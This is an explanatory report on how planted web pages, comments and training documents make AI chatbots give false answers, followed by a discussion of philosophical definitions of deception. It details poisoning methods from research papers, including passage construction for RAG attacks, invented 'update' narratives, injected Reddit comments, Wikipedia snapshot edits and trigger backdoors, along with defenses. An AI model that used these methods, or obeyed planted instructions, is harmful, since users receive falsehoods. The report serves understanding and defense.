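# When manipulated sources make AI systems misinform people, and whether that is deception

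## How can someone change a chatbot's answers by changing what it reads?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, compose their answers from text that other people wrote. This text includes the huge collection that a company uses to build the system and the web pages that the system fetches while it prepares an answer. Anyone can publish a web page, so a person who wants a chatbot to give a particular false answer does not need to break into the company's computers, and may only need to put the falsehood where the system will pick it up. In this report, a manipulator is a person or organisation that does this on purpose, and planted content is whatever they place there, whether a false claim or a hidden instruction to the system.

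People who then ask the chatbot get a false answer. It is disputed whether anyone has deceived them and, if so, who did. A harmless experiment from February 2026 raises most of the disputed issues.

### The hot-dog experiment

Lily Ray works in search engine optimisation, the trade of making web pages rank well in search results. Ray told Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, that a single article published anywhere on the internet could change the answers ChatGPT and Google's AI tools give other people. In On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, a radio broadcast of May 2026, Germain recalled that he found this hard to believe. So he tried it on his personal website, which gets little traffic and which he described as "basically a business card".

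He wrote the article in about 20 minutes. Titled "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", it claimed that competitive hot-dog eating is a popular hobby among technology reporters and ranked them by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. He put himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs, above real colleagues who had given permission and some reporters he had made up. "Every word is a lie," he wrote in his BBC article on the stunt, which eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) quoted at length.

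Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews (the generated summaries at the top of Google Search) were giving his ranking as fact. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, did not repeat it. Gizmodo said Claude might have been more discerning or slower to pick up the page. If Claude never fetched the page, its answer is not evidence that it resisted the manipulation.

Some early answers mentioned that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then added "this is not satire" to his page, and for a while the chatbots seemed to him to treat the claim more seriously. This is only his impression, and the answers vary between attempts anyway, but if he is right, the page's own assurance was enough to change them. He also published a list of traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When he described it in a Scientific American podcast interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved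 hot dog eating glory*, the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, ran the search during the recording. The AI Overview named Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who supposedly manages traffic while spinning three hoops.

Google and OpenAI told Germain, in his paraphrase, that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. They also objected that nobody asks who the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist is. The objection has some merit. Gizmodo checked search trends for the topic and found a flat line, so Germain's page had almost no competition. Researchers call a topic with few reliable sources a data void, and a search on one returns whatever there is. Established subjects are harder to manipulate, and Germain expects AI tools to do well on Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree. But he also found the same trick working on questions people do ask. For instance, a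 brand of cannabis gummies had got AI tools to repeat its false claim that they have no side effects. Southern reported in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (2026) that Google has since made explicit that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. According to India TV, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer later questions about how they deal with spam.

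The false answer faded unevenly. Germain told On Point that it had lasted for weeks. When eDiscovery Today asked the question on 23 February, ChatGPT replied that no such ranking was known, and Gemini mentioned Germain's article but described it as a satirical test of AI search. In May, On Point's host asked on air and got an answer that called the claim a deliberate hoax. Yet when Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page naming herself champion, the chatbot still named Germain. He guesses that his BBC article had given his claim more weight in the search results, even though he wrote there that the claim was false.

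### Training, search and memory

Each of these products uses a language model, a program that continues text. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. Engineers train the model by running it over an enormous collection of documents and repeatedly adjusting its billions of internal numbers so that the words that actually come next in those documents become more probable. The model stores only those numbers from training. It can reproduce much of what the documents contained, including some often-repeated passages nearly word for word, but it does not keep the documents themselves or a record of which page a fact came from.

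A chatbot's training data end at a date called the knowledge cutoff. To answer questions about anything later, or too obscure for the training data, the system needs retrieval, which means searching the web or a store of documents and passing the results to the model before it answers. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), published by the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a case that illustrates the difference between answering from training data and answering with retrieval. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, journalists at Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and it replied, "That didn't happen". The version they used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ChatGPT the same prompt, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI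 is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. More likely, the software ran a search the second time but not the first. Automated routing decides whether to search each time a user asks a question, and the companies do not disclose how.

The same reasoning applies to the hot dogs. A claim that Germain published on one day could hardly have got into a finished model by the next, and Landymore, in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, accordingly explained the trick as one that works on web search, where the system looks for what its training data lack. In simplified form, the model is computing

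P(next word | provider's instructions, notes about the user, retrieved pages, question, answer so far)

where the bar means "given". Germain had no access to the model's numbers or to the company's instructions. He changed one item to the right of the bar, the retrieved pages, and with his article in that place his own name became a likely continuation. No step in the calculation checks what happened in South Dakota. Such caution as the chatbots showed, when they noted a possible joke, had to come out of the same prediction.

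A manipulator can plant content in pages that a chatbot looks up when it answers, which is called retrieval poisoning. They can also tamper with the training data to change the model's parameters, so that the effect appears even without a search. This is called training poisoning. Researchers have tested both methods in experiments.

The "notes about the user" in the formula are what the system keeps between conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes saved memories, which are details a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, from the use of past chats. A past mention of liking Thai food, for example, may affect a later suggestion for lunch. These notes can be stored in several places at once, and OpenAI warns users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT saved from it. Memory is not training, since the notes stay with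 one user's account and do not change the model's numbers. It therefore cannot explain why strangers all over the world could get Germain's ranking. But a falsehood saved in someone's memories could affect the answers that person gets long after the conversation it came from, which is a narrower version of the worry in CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

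### From the page to the user's belief

A case like this involves four parties. Germain was the manipulator, though an unusual one because he meant to reveal the trick. The AI system was ChatGPT or one of Google's tools, each a language model with search software around it. The provider is the company that builds and runs the system, here OpenAI or Google. The user is whoever typed in the question.

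The falsehood reached users through a fairly ordinary process. Germain published his page, and the search software indexed it along with the rest of the web. When a user asked about hot-dog-eating journalists, the system ran a search, found little except Germain's page, and gave the text to the model, which wrote an answer from it. The provider's product displayed that answer under the provider's name, sometimes with a link, and the user decided whether to believe it.

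The evidence for this last step is the weakest. A reader on Germain's own website can see that he wrote the page declaring himself champion, and may discount the claim. In an AI answer, that cue shrinks to a small link or disappears, and the claim seems to come from a leading technology company, which can lend it authority, according to Newser's *It Was Frighteningly Easy to Make AI Believe a Hot Dog Lie* (2026). Landymore repeated a figure from Germain's article that people are 58 percent less likely to click on a link when an AI Overview appears above it. Nick Hagar, a Northwestern University researcher who studies how people get news from AI, told a panel that users know the answers are imperfect but keep asking because it is so convenient, CJR (2026) reported. However, fewer clicks don't show that people believe the answers more, and none of this evidence shows that anyone believed Germain's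 claim to the title.

A link to a source also doesn't guarantee that an answer is sound. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Jacob Montgomery, Umar Iqbal and Haofei Xu of Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. Nearly 65% of the searches worded as questions produced an AI Overview, against 9.5% of the others, so people who ask in plain language are more likely to get an AI-written answer. The team split the overviews into 98,020 checkable claims and compared each with the pages that the overview cited. According to WashU (2026), the university's own summary, those pages failed to support or contradicted about 11% of the claims, although the cited sites were on average more credible than the ordinary first-page results. Many unsupported claims therefore appear without any sign that someone manipulated the sources.

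People who believe a manipulated answer can lose money. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man used poisoned AI Overviews to pass himself off to women as a professional American football player, and that he and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of them (Dupré, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, 2026). Experience offers only partial protection. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), ProPublica investigative reporter Justin Elliott describes thinking for a time that he had missed something major in a story, until he traced the problem to a loop of unreliable AI answers and a real company's fictional website.

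If the allegation in the Oregon case is true, the women ended up with a false belief that someone intended them to have. If the man had told each of them himself that he played in the NFL, everyone would call it deception. When an AI system makes the false claim instead, the system may have no representation that the claim is false, and the company behind it did not want the claim made. The manipulator may never have said anything to the user.

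One could call such a case deception, because someone set out to produce a false belief and used the machine to do it. One could also call it honest error, because the system treated an unreliable page as reliable and neither the software nor anyone at the provider intended a falsehood. eDiscovery Today gives a similar example, in which Gemini picked up Ariana Grande's joke about Lady Gaga being two days older than her. A third possible label is hallucination, which means a false statement that the model produces without a source that says it, but people also use the word for planted answers. When Pierre-Louis asked Germain what other "funny hallucinations" people had got from these tools, he told her about the traffic police he had invented.

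## How does planted text become a false answer?

Researchers have tested both retrieval poisoning, the method behind Germain's hot-dog ranking, and training poisoning, but their experiments differ so much that results for one are weak evidence about the other. For instance, a well-known 2025 experiment tested whether 250 planted documents could make a model write gibberish, not whether they could make it repeat a false claim.

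### How a search picks out a passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a component called the retriever picks a few texts for each question from a store, which can be a company's own documents, a copy of Wikipedia or the open web.

Many retrievers work by comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers. A neural network called an encoder turns every passage in the store into a vector of several hundred numbers. Its developers have trained it so that texts about similar things get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the software gives each passage a score. A common choice is the dot product:

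score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

Here q₁ to qₙ are the question's numbers and p₁ to pₙ are the passage's. If each vector had just two numbers, a passage at (3, 1) would score 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 against a question at (2, 1), while a passage at (0, 2) would score only 2×0 + 1×2 = 2. The retriever passes the k highest-scoring passages to the model, where k is often five or ten. Other systems score passages by the words they share with the question, or combine the two methods. Either way, the score measures how close a passage is to the question, so a false passage about the right topic can score as high as a true one.

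### The two conditions

A planted passage therefore has to get past two steps. The retriever must pick it, and once the model has it, it must move the model to the answer the manipulator wants. This analysis goes back to Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, who called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. If the false answer never appears without the passage, the chance of success is a product:

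P(false answer) = P(retriever picks the passage) × P(false answer, given that it did)

The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeats the question matches it very well but contains no answer, while a passage that forcefully states the false answer may not resemble the question. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one to match the question and one to make the false claim. In their simplest version, the first part was the question itself, and GPT-4 wrote the second.

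The test covered 100 factual questions from each of three standard collections. For one collection, Natural Questions, the store held 2,681,468 genuine Wikipedia passages. Five planted passages per question were enough to make Google's PaLM 2 give the chosen false answer 97 percent of the time. Without them, the system answered 70 percent of the questions correctly.

The team also tested passages that met only one condition. Passages that only repeated the question reached the model every time, but the false answer followed in just 3 percent of cases. Passages that made the claim without repeating the question succeeded in 69 percent, because the retriever missed about half of them. On another collection, HotpotQA, the claim alone succeeded every time, since a false statement about the topic was already close enough to the question. So a manipulator doesn't always have to tailor the text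 to the question. Germain's title alone was close to any question about hot-dog-eating journalists.

The 97 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the model usually saw only planted text. The retriever passed it five passages, and the researchers had planted five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) objects that the method works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved.

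In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) let the manipulator plant only one document per question. Each document described invented events that had overturned the once-accepted correct answer, then listed authorities that now agreed on the false one. In one example, about who played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the planted passage notes that older cast lists named Greg Wise, then adds the false claim that newly catalogued studio contracts show it was Hugh Grant. Such a story gives the model a reason to set aside any contrary evidence it has.

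Across three question collections and four models, the invented histories succeeded in 61 to 91 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 46 percent for PoisonedRAG's passages when limited to one per question. Better retrieval doesn't explain the difference. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for only 47 percent of questions with the invented histories and 90 percent with PoisonedRAG's passages, yet the histories still succeeded about twice as often or more. These ranking figures also count documents planted for other questions. The wording of a passage seems to matter a great deal once the model receives it, although Lu and colleagues warn that they haven't shown why the models preferred one claim to another.

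The test made the planted passages easy to retrieve. In the Natural Questions store, they made up nearly half the text, with 100 planted passages beside only 115 to 127 genuine ones. The MS-MARCO store was larger, with 9,139 genuine passages, and the attack's success rate fell to 61 to 63 percent. All four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each result comes from a single run.

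*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether planted documents were retrieved and generated no answers. It used 623 questions and two small collections of scientific and medical texts, with five documents planted per question, about 0.1 percent of each collection. In a test with a modern vector-based retriever, a manipulator who knew the full question and included it in the documents could get at least one into the top ten results for every question.

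Real manipulators rarely know the exact wording of a question, so the team also planted documents that contained only a few of its words. In a test on 162 longer questions, documents containing two randomly chosen words, about a fifth of the meaningful words, reached the top ten 39.5 percent of the time. With four words, the rate rose to 89.5 percent. These tests used a retriever that combined word matching with a simpler kind of vector. Genuine evidence often stayed in the results too. When five documents containing the full question were planted, the top ten included a relevant genuine document for 54.7 percent of the questions in the scientific collection, down from 66.3 percent. In such cases the model receives both the planted text and the evidence against it, and its answer depends on how it handles the conflict.

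### Short comments on pages that already rank

A real web search is harder to manipulate than these stores, because a planted page competes with the whole web and a search engine doesn't rank pages only by how well they match the question. A manipulator can get around this by adding text to a page that already ranks well.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell Tech study, examined three open-source deep-research agents, AI systems that run many searches for one question and then write a long report with citations. Despite running many searches, the agents kept returning to the same pages on Reddit, YouTube and similar sites across 176 questions on 11 topics. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Anyone can comment on many of these pages.

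The researchers used software to intercept search results on their way to the agent and add a sentence of about 13 words to the snippet from one frequently retrieved page. They posted nothing online. In one example, the sentence praised an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. The agent's report recommended the restaurant alongside real ones and cited the Reddit thread.

The numbers need some care. The planted text reached the agents in 57 to 76 percent of runs. The abstract also gives a figure of 38 to 51 percent, which is the share of reports that named the invented product or business among runs where the planted text had got through. Over all runs the share was 22 to 37 percent. For the agent called Co-STORM, the product from the last section works out as

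0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 0.307

so about 31 percent of its reports named the planted entity. The weaker point for the manipulator was often retrieval, which differed from run to run because the agents word their searches differently each time.

Planted text had less effect in longer pages, but it still worked. When the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, those words were at most 4 percent of what the agents retrieved. Among reports from runs in which the agents received the planted text, 30 to 53 percent still included the invented name. The effect also varied by subject. An invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 percent of such reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0 to 30 percent. The researchers suspect that models are more likely to discount claims about unknown cryptocurrencies, but there were few runs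 per topic.

After a draft became public, moderators of Reddit communities on medical supplements said people were already trying this in their communities. The team then simulated an attack with 460 questions about supplements, most of which the US drug regulator had not approved. The agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of its reports.

The headline of Antipov (2026), *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit"), overstates the study it reports. All three agents in the study ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model. The Cornell researchers could not intercept searches inside OpenAI's or Google's products, and they considered it unethical to plant falsehoods on the live web, so they only counted those products' citations. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1 percent of its citations from sites with user-written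 content, while OpenAI Deep Research took three of its 748 from such sites. Google's product therefore looks more exposed, but the researchers didn't measure whether an attack would work on either.

They also cite a study by Mochizuki and colleagues, who found that 7 to 30 percent of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easy for outsiders to modify. Uncontrolled cases like the hot-dog page are more direct evidence about the products people use.

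### Planted claims and planted instructions

The planted text discussed so far makes a false claim, which the model uses as evidence. A manipulator can also plant an instruction for the model, such as to give a particular answer whenever someone asks a particular question. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes through a document instead of from the user.

A planted instruction can work because a language model receives the provider's rules, the user's question and the retrieved page as one stretch of text, all to the right of the bar in the formula from the previous section. Developers train models to treat these parts differently, but nothing in the format forces a model to do so. An instruction can also tell a system to leave something out or save a note for later, without making any claim about facts. Some companies have tried to get favourable notes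 into assistants' memories this way.

Zou and colleagues compared planted instructions with planted claims. On Natural Questions, the instructions succeeded 62 percent of the time and the claims 97 percent, partly because the retriever picked fewer of the instructions. On HotpotQA, where it picked nearly all of both, the figures were 93 and 99 percent. The models they tested are old, and developers have since worked on making models ignore commands in documents, so the results may be different today.

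A command to a machine looks out of place in an article about films, and Zou and colleagues cite earlier work that detected such commands with few false alarms. A false claim about a film is harder to spot because it looks like any other sentence about a film. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, describe the planted passages they defend against as encoding "a false fact, not an instruction". A chatbot that reliably refused every command in a web page could still repeat Germain's ranking, because his article contained no commands. The line "this is not satire", which he added later, was also a claim, in this case about the page itself.

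A planted claim gives the model bad evidence, and a careful person with the same evidence and no other knowledge might make the same mistake. When the planted text is an instruction, the model may have good evidence in the same set of pages and still answer against it. This comparison leaves open whether a model can believe anything.

### Planting text in the training data

During pre-training, the long first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next word in documents. If some of those documents say that California is larger than Texas, the model becomes slightly more likely to repeat that claim. Documents that give the correct areas make it less likely to do so.

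Training poisoning works only if the planted text gets into the pre-training data and its effect survives later training. After pre-training, developers usually train the model on example conversations, and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. These later phases turn a program that continues text into a chatbot, and they might also remove the effect of the planted text.

Planting text in a model's training data may be feasible. Developers often train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even if another editor soon reverts it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that a manipulator could alter at least 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia makes up 4.3 percent of the text in the open training collection that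 Zhang and colleagues used, so they estimate that a manipulator could alter up to 0.27 percent of the collection through Wikipedia alone.

They then trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent was planted text. To test planted beliefs, they wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. The planted documents were imitation chats in which an assistant always favoured the chosen product or gave the wrong fact. The researchers set aside some wordings of each question for testing.

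After both later phases of training, the models still leaned towards the planted side on these unseen wordings. One 7-billion-parameter model denied that Texas is larger than California and invented areas for both states to support this. The effect needs no special phrase in the user's question, so it could reach anyone who asks about the topic. However, the main test was fairly lenient. It counted the planted belief as a success if the model gave the false one of two ready-made answers the higher probability, which a user might not see in ordinary conversation.

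In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training collection, by replacing 0.001 percent of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the result were more likely to produce harmful medical errors, but they matched clean models on standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have had no warning. The study tested whether a model became less reliable about medicine, whereas the retrieval experiments tested whether it gave a particular answer that a manipulator had picked. Carew, who summarised the study for physicians, points out that it used only one training collection.

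The experiment with 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It tested a "denial-of-service" backdoor. In the planted documents, a rare string called a trigger is followed by random characters. A model trained on them writes gibberish when the trigger appears and behaves normally when it doesn't. The gibberish wouldn't lead anyone to believe anything false, so the experiment doesn't show that a few hundred web pages can plant a falsehood in a large model, although people often cite it as proof of this.

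In the study, larger models did not need proportionally more planted documents, even though they train on more text. With 250 documents the backdoor worked in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and with 100 it failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. At the usual ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, both percentages come to roughly 420,000 tokens.

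The same number of documents may well not be enough for false claims. A trigger string appears nowhere else in the training data, so the planted documents are the only evidence about what follows it. A false statement about the area of Texas is contradicted by every atlas and encyclopedia entry that gives the correct figure. On topics that hardly anyone has written about, far fewer documents would contradict a planted claim, so a few hundred planted documents might well be enough. This is a guess based on how training works, and the experiment did not test it.

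Zhang, Rando and colleagues also report an effect at 0.001 percent, which could cause a similar mix-up, but that result was for triggered gibberish. They tested planted beliefs only at 0.1 percent, 100 times as much. If they divided this evenly among the 100 comparisons, each got about a million tokens. That is only two or three times what 250 documents contain, so planting a claim may not be much harder than planting gibberish, at least in a small model. But their attempt to disable a model's safety training did not last through the later phases, so what holds for one kind of planted behaviour may not hold for another.

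None of these training experiments used a current commercial chatbot. The models had at most 13 billion parameters in the 250-document study and 7 billion in the study of planted beliefs, where training also covered only about 5 percent of a full run. Outsiders can't run a controlled test on a commercial model because they don't control its training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless test patterns in their own training data and check which ones survive.

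### Lasting effects and repairs

Both routes can start from the same act, though they work quite differently afterwards. A page that a chatbot finds today may also end up in the training data for next year's model, so a network that publishes propaganda in bulk, like the pro-Russian Pravda network, could reach users either way.

A retrieved falsehood lasts as long as its page stays online and keeps ranking in search results. Moderators may delete a comment within hours, and search engines drop old pages. The Cornell team did not measure how long planted comments survive, but they mention an extreme case on Chinese Wikipedia, where one editor's hundreds of invented articles about Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade. Deleting a page does not remove its falsehoods from a model already trained on it, and the next model may be trained on an archived copy.

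Retrieval poisoning can work within a day and on different companies' systems, as it did for Germain, but it only affects questions for which the system finds the planted page. A belief planted in training affects everyone who asks that model about the topic, even if they never turn on web search. However, the attacker has to wait for a new model, and the belief reaches only models trained on the planted text.

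Planted text is also much easier to trace when a system retrieves it than when a model was trained on it. A provider can log which pages a system fetched, remove one and run the question again to see whether the answer changes. Users can't always tell which pages mattered, because a page can influence an answer without being cited. There is no comparable list for a trained model, so someone who suspects a planted belief would have to search the training data for likely sources. Users can't do that, and providers can only do it if they kept the data. Backdoors that need a trigger are even harder to trace. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned models to write gibberish in response to a trigger, and without the trigger they could not tell those models' responses from those of clean ones.

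A provider can block a planted page once it knows which page is responsible, but finding unknown ones automatically is hard. The Cornell team tried blocking all user-written sites, which stopped the attack and barely lowered the scores for report quality, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that those scores don't capture what a report loses when it can't draw on ordinary people's experience. They also tried a filter for odd-looking text, but it would have tended to flag real comments instead of the planted sentences, which were more fluent on average. Having a language model check every retrieved page would have increased model calls by 33 to 61 percent. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting documents that share too many words with the question. This caught exact copies, but a stricter version also rejected many genuine documents that users needed.

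Bin Munir and colleagues got better results by combining three checks. Their system uses a second encoder to compare the retrieved passages with one another and keeps the largest group of similar ones, then drops any that open with a near copy of the question. When these two checks disagree, a language model answers the question from memory and rejects passages that clearly contradict its answer. Against PoisonedRAG-style passages, the attack's success rate on three question collections fell from 67, 87 and 64 percent to 3, 14 and 4 percent. The share of correct answers recovered to between 58 and 76 percent, compared with 74 to 82 percent without planted text.

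Manipulators can adapt to this. When they reworded the copied question, the attack succeeded 32 percent of the time on Natural Questions. Running the memory check on every question cut that only to 15 percent and added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The main tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. The memory check also deliberately lets through passages that seem to report a legitimate update, so that the system can learn new information, and the planted documents in *ToxicRAG* are written to look like such updates. Nobody seems to have tested the check against those documents. On a subject like hot-dog-eating journalists, the model has no memory to check against.

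Repairing a trained model takes more work. Developers can filter the data before training, but nobody can read trillions of words, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues expect most automatic filters to miss planted beliefs because they are written in ordinary English. If a developer finds the problem after training, the surest fix is to remove the documents and train again. In the researchers' experiment, the standard later phases of training did not undo the planted beliefs, although training aimed at a specific known falsehood might.

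A cheaper option is to leave the model as it is and check its output. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs*, a summary of the Nature Medicine study by HealthManagement.org, describes one such check, in which software compares a model's medical statements with a structured database of established biomedical facts. This can work in medicine because specialists already maintain such databases, but it would not have caught a false claim about a small restaurant in Austin.

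## What counts as deception?

If any of these methods works, someone reads a false answer and may believe it. Whether anybody has deceived that person depends on what deception requires, which philosophers debated long before chatbots existed. Their examples involve people misleading each other. These are easier to judge than cases where an AI system passes on the false claim, so they are useful for testing definitions. Courts have their own tests for fraud, which need not match any philosopher's definition of deception.

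### The traditional definition

James Edwin Mahon's survey of the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), starts from a dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false". This definition covers cases with no deceiver, such as a white object that looks red in a certain light. It also covers speakers who mislead someone unintentionally. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis.

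The traditional definition excludes both cases because it requires a deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally and to know or believe that it is false. Steffi never meant Paul to think of the wrong Lewis, so by this definition she didn't deceive him. Philosophers who insist on intention would say she misled him, which to them means causing a false belief, intentionally or not.

"Deceive" is also a success verb, like "cure". A doctor who treats a patient hasn't cured them if they stay ill. If Sophie tells Nicole that she has no homework and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has lied without deceiving anyone. The resulting belief must also be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade Gris is. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but says he is in the cemetery, where Gris happens to be. Ibbieta lied, because he said what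 he believed to be false to convince the guards, but he didn't deceive them about where Gris was.

In other ways, lying has stricter requirements than deceiving. As lying is usually defined, a liar must make a statement and address it to the person they want to convince, but someone can deceive without doing either. For example, a single person can deceive people by wearing a wedding ring. Kant gives the example of someone who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. People can also deceive with true statements. Suppose a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex this week, and she answers that the ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also had a date with the ex last night. If her boyfriend concludes that they haven't met, she has deceived him.

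A deceiver doesn't have to speak to the victim either. Two men who think the FBI is tapping their phone might mention a false midnight pick-up to mislead the agents. They address only each other, so on the usual definition they aren't lying to the agents, but they do deceive them if the agents believe it. According to Mahon, someone can also lie to people through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine.

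### Deceivers with no opinion

Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in, but he convinces Gertrude that it is safe when it is in fact dangerous. The traditional definition doesn't count this as deception, because Michael never believed that the bridge was dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Carson gives a wider definition that includes this case. He says that one person deceives another by intentionally causing them to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe to be true.

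The traditional definition requires the deceiver to believe that the claim is false, while Carson's requires only that the deceiver not believe it is true. Anyone with consistent beliefs who thinks a claim is false also doesn't believe it is true, so Carson's definition covers all the traditional cases and adds people who have no view on the claim.

In a second example, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real one also lives. When Evelyn phones to say she is looking at a rabbit, Alyce can't tell which one Evelyn sees. If it is the fake, Alyce has caused Evelyn to believe something false, which Alyce herself neither believes nor disbelieves.

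Mahon doesn't think such cases force anyone to give up the traditional definition. A defender could say that Michael deceives Gertrude about whether he knows anything about the bridge, which is something he has a view on. That may be right, but the deception would then be about Michael's knowledge, and Gertrude is in danger because of her belief about the bridge.

### The evidence condition

Whether someone has been deceived may also depend on how the false belief was caused. Mahon illustrates this with examples from the philosopher G. Fuller, in which Andrew wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. Suppose Andrew operates on Ben's brain, and Ben wakes up believing in vampires. Andrew has intentionally caused a belief that he knows to be false, yet it sounds wrong to say that he deceived Ben. The same goes for drugs and electric shocks. Suppose instead that Andrew gets Ben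 to read a book that claims to prove that the vampires exist, and the book convinces him. On this view, Andrew still hasn't deceived Ben, but he would have if he had written the book himself.

Mahon defended a definition of this kind in 2007, so he is a participant in the debate he surveys. His definition adds to the traditional one a requirement that the deceiver bring about evidence in order to cause the false belief, and that the victim hold the belief on the basis of that evidence. Andrew therefore doesn't deceive Ben through brain surgery, because it gives Ben no evidence, or through somebody else's book, because Andrew didn't bring about the evidence in it. The definition also covers causing someone to keep a false belief they would otherwise have dropped.

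The verdict on the borrowed book is hard to accept, because Andrew knows the book is wrong and gives it to Ben for that reason. If he also recommends it as reliable, the recommendation is evidence he himself brought about, so he deceives Ben even by Mahon's standard. If he just leaves the book on Ben's table, it is doubtful whether he deceives him.

Much then depends on what "bringing about" evidence means. Kant's bag-packer only arranged his things in a misleading way, and that seems to be enough. One could argue that Andrew's case is different, because the bag suggests a holiday only because of how it was used, whereas the book contains the same false claim on any table. But Ben would not have seen the claim if Andrew hadn't put the book on his table. The condition therefore clearly covers people who write false evidence, but it is much less clear whether it covers people who pass on somebody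 else's.

### Silence, ignorance and accidents

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan took a far broader view in a 1977 paper. According to Mahon, they recognise four results of deception: the victim gains a false belief, keeps a false belief, loses a true belief or fails to gain a true belief. A deceiver can cause any of these or simply allow it, so there are eight forms of deception, and none requires intention.

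On this view, someone deceives a friend by hiding part of a newspaper so that the friend won't learn of a distant earthquake. An employee also deceives others by letting them believe a news story that the chief executive resigned for health reasons, when the employee knows that the company forced him out. Parents who don't correct a child's belief in Santa Claus deceive the child by omission.

Mahon objects that ignorance is different from error. A person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia has made no mistake, unlike a person who thinks it is Riga. Keeping someone ignorant may be wrong, but on his view it deceives them only if they end up with a false belief. This objection doesn't apply to the employee's colleagues or the child, who do hold false beliefs, so one can accept their cases as deception and still reject the newspaper case.

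Dropping the requirement that deception be intentional has a larger effect, because it makes Steffi a deceiver, along with anyone who passes on a wrong date in good faith. Ordinary English offers some support for dropping it, since people say that appearances deceive. Mahon cites five works that allow inadvertent or mistaken deception and six that reject it. One of the five is by Fuller, who supplied the vampire examples.

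### Definitions that ask who benefits

People who study AI have a practical reason to define deception without referring to intention or belief, since there is no agreement on whether software has either. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, uses a functional definition from biologists' work on animal communication, based on what a signal does rather than the sender's state of mind. Under this definition, an untrue signal is deception only if it benefits the sender, and otherwise it is an error.

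Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a long survey of the field, turn this idea into a formal definition. A signaller sends a signal Y. The receiver forms a belief X and takes an action A. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A benefits the signaller, or could do so.
2. A is a rational thing to do for someone who believes X.
3. X does not match what the signaller believes.

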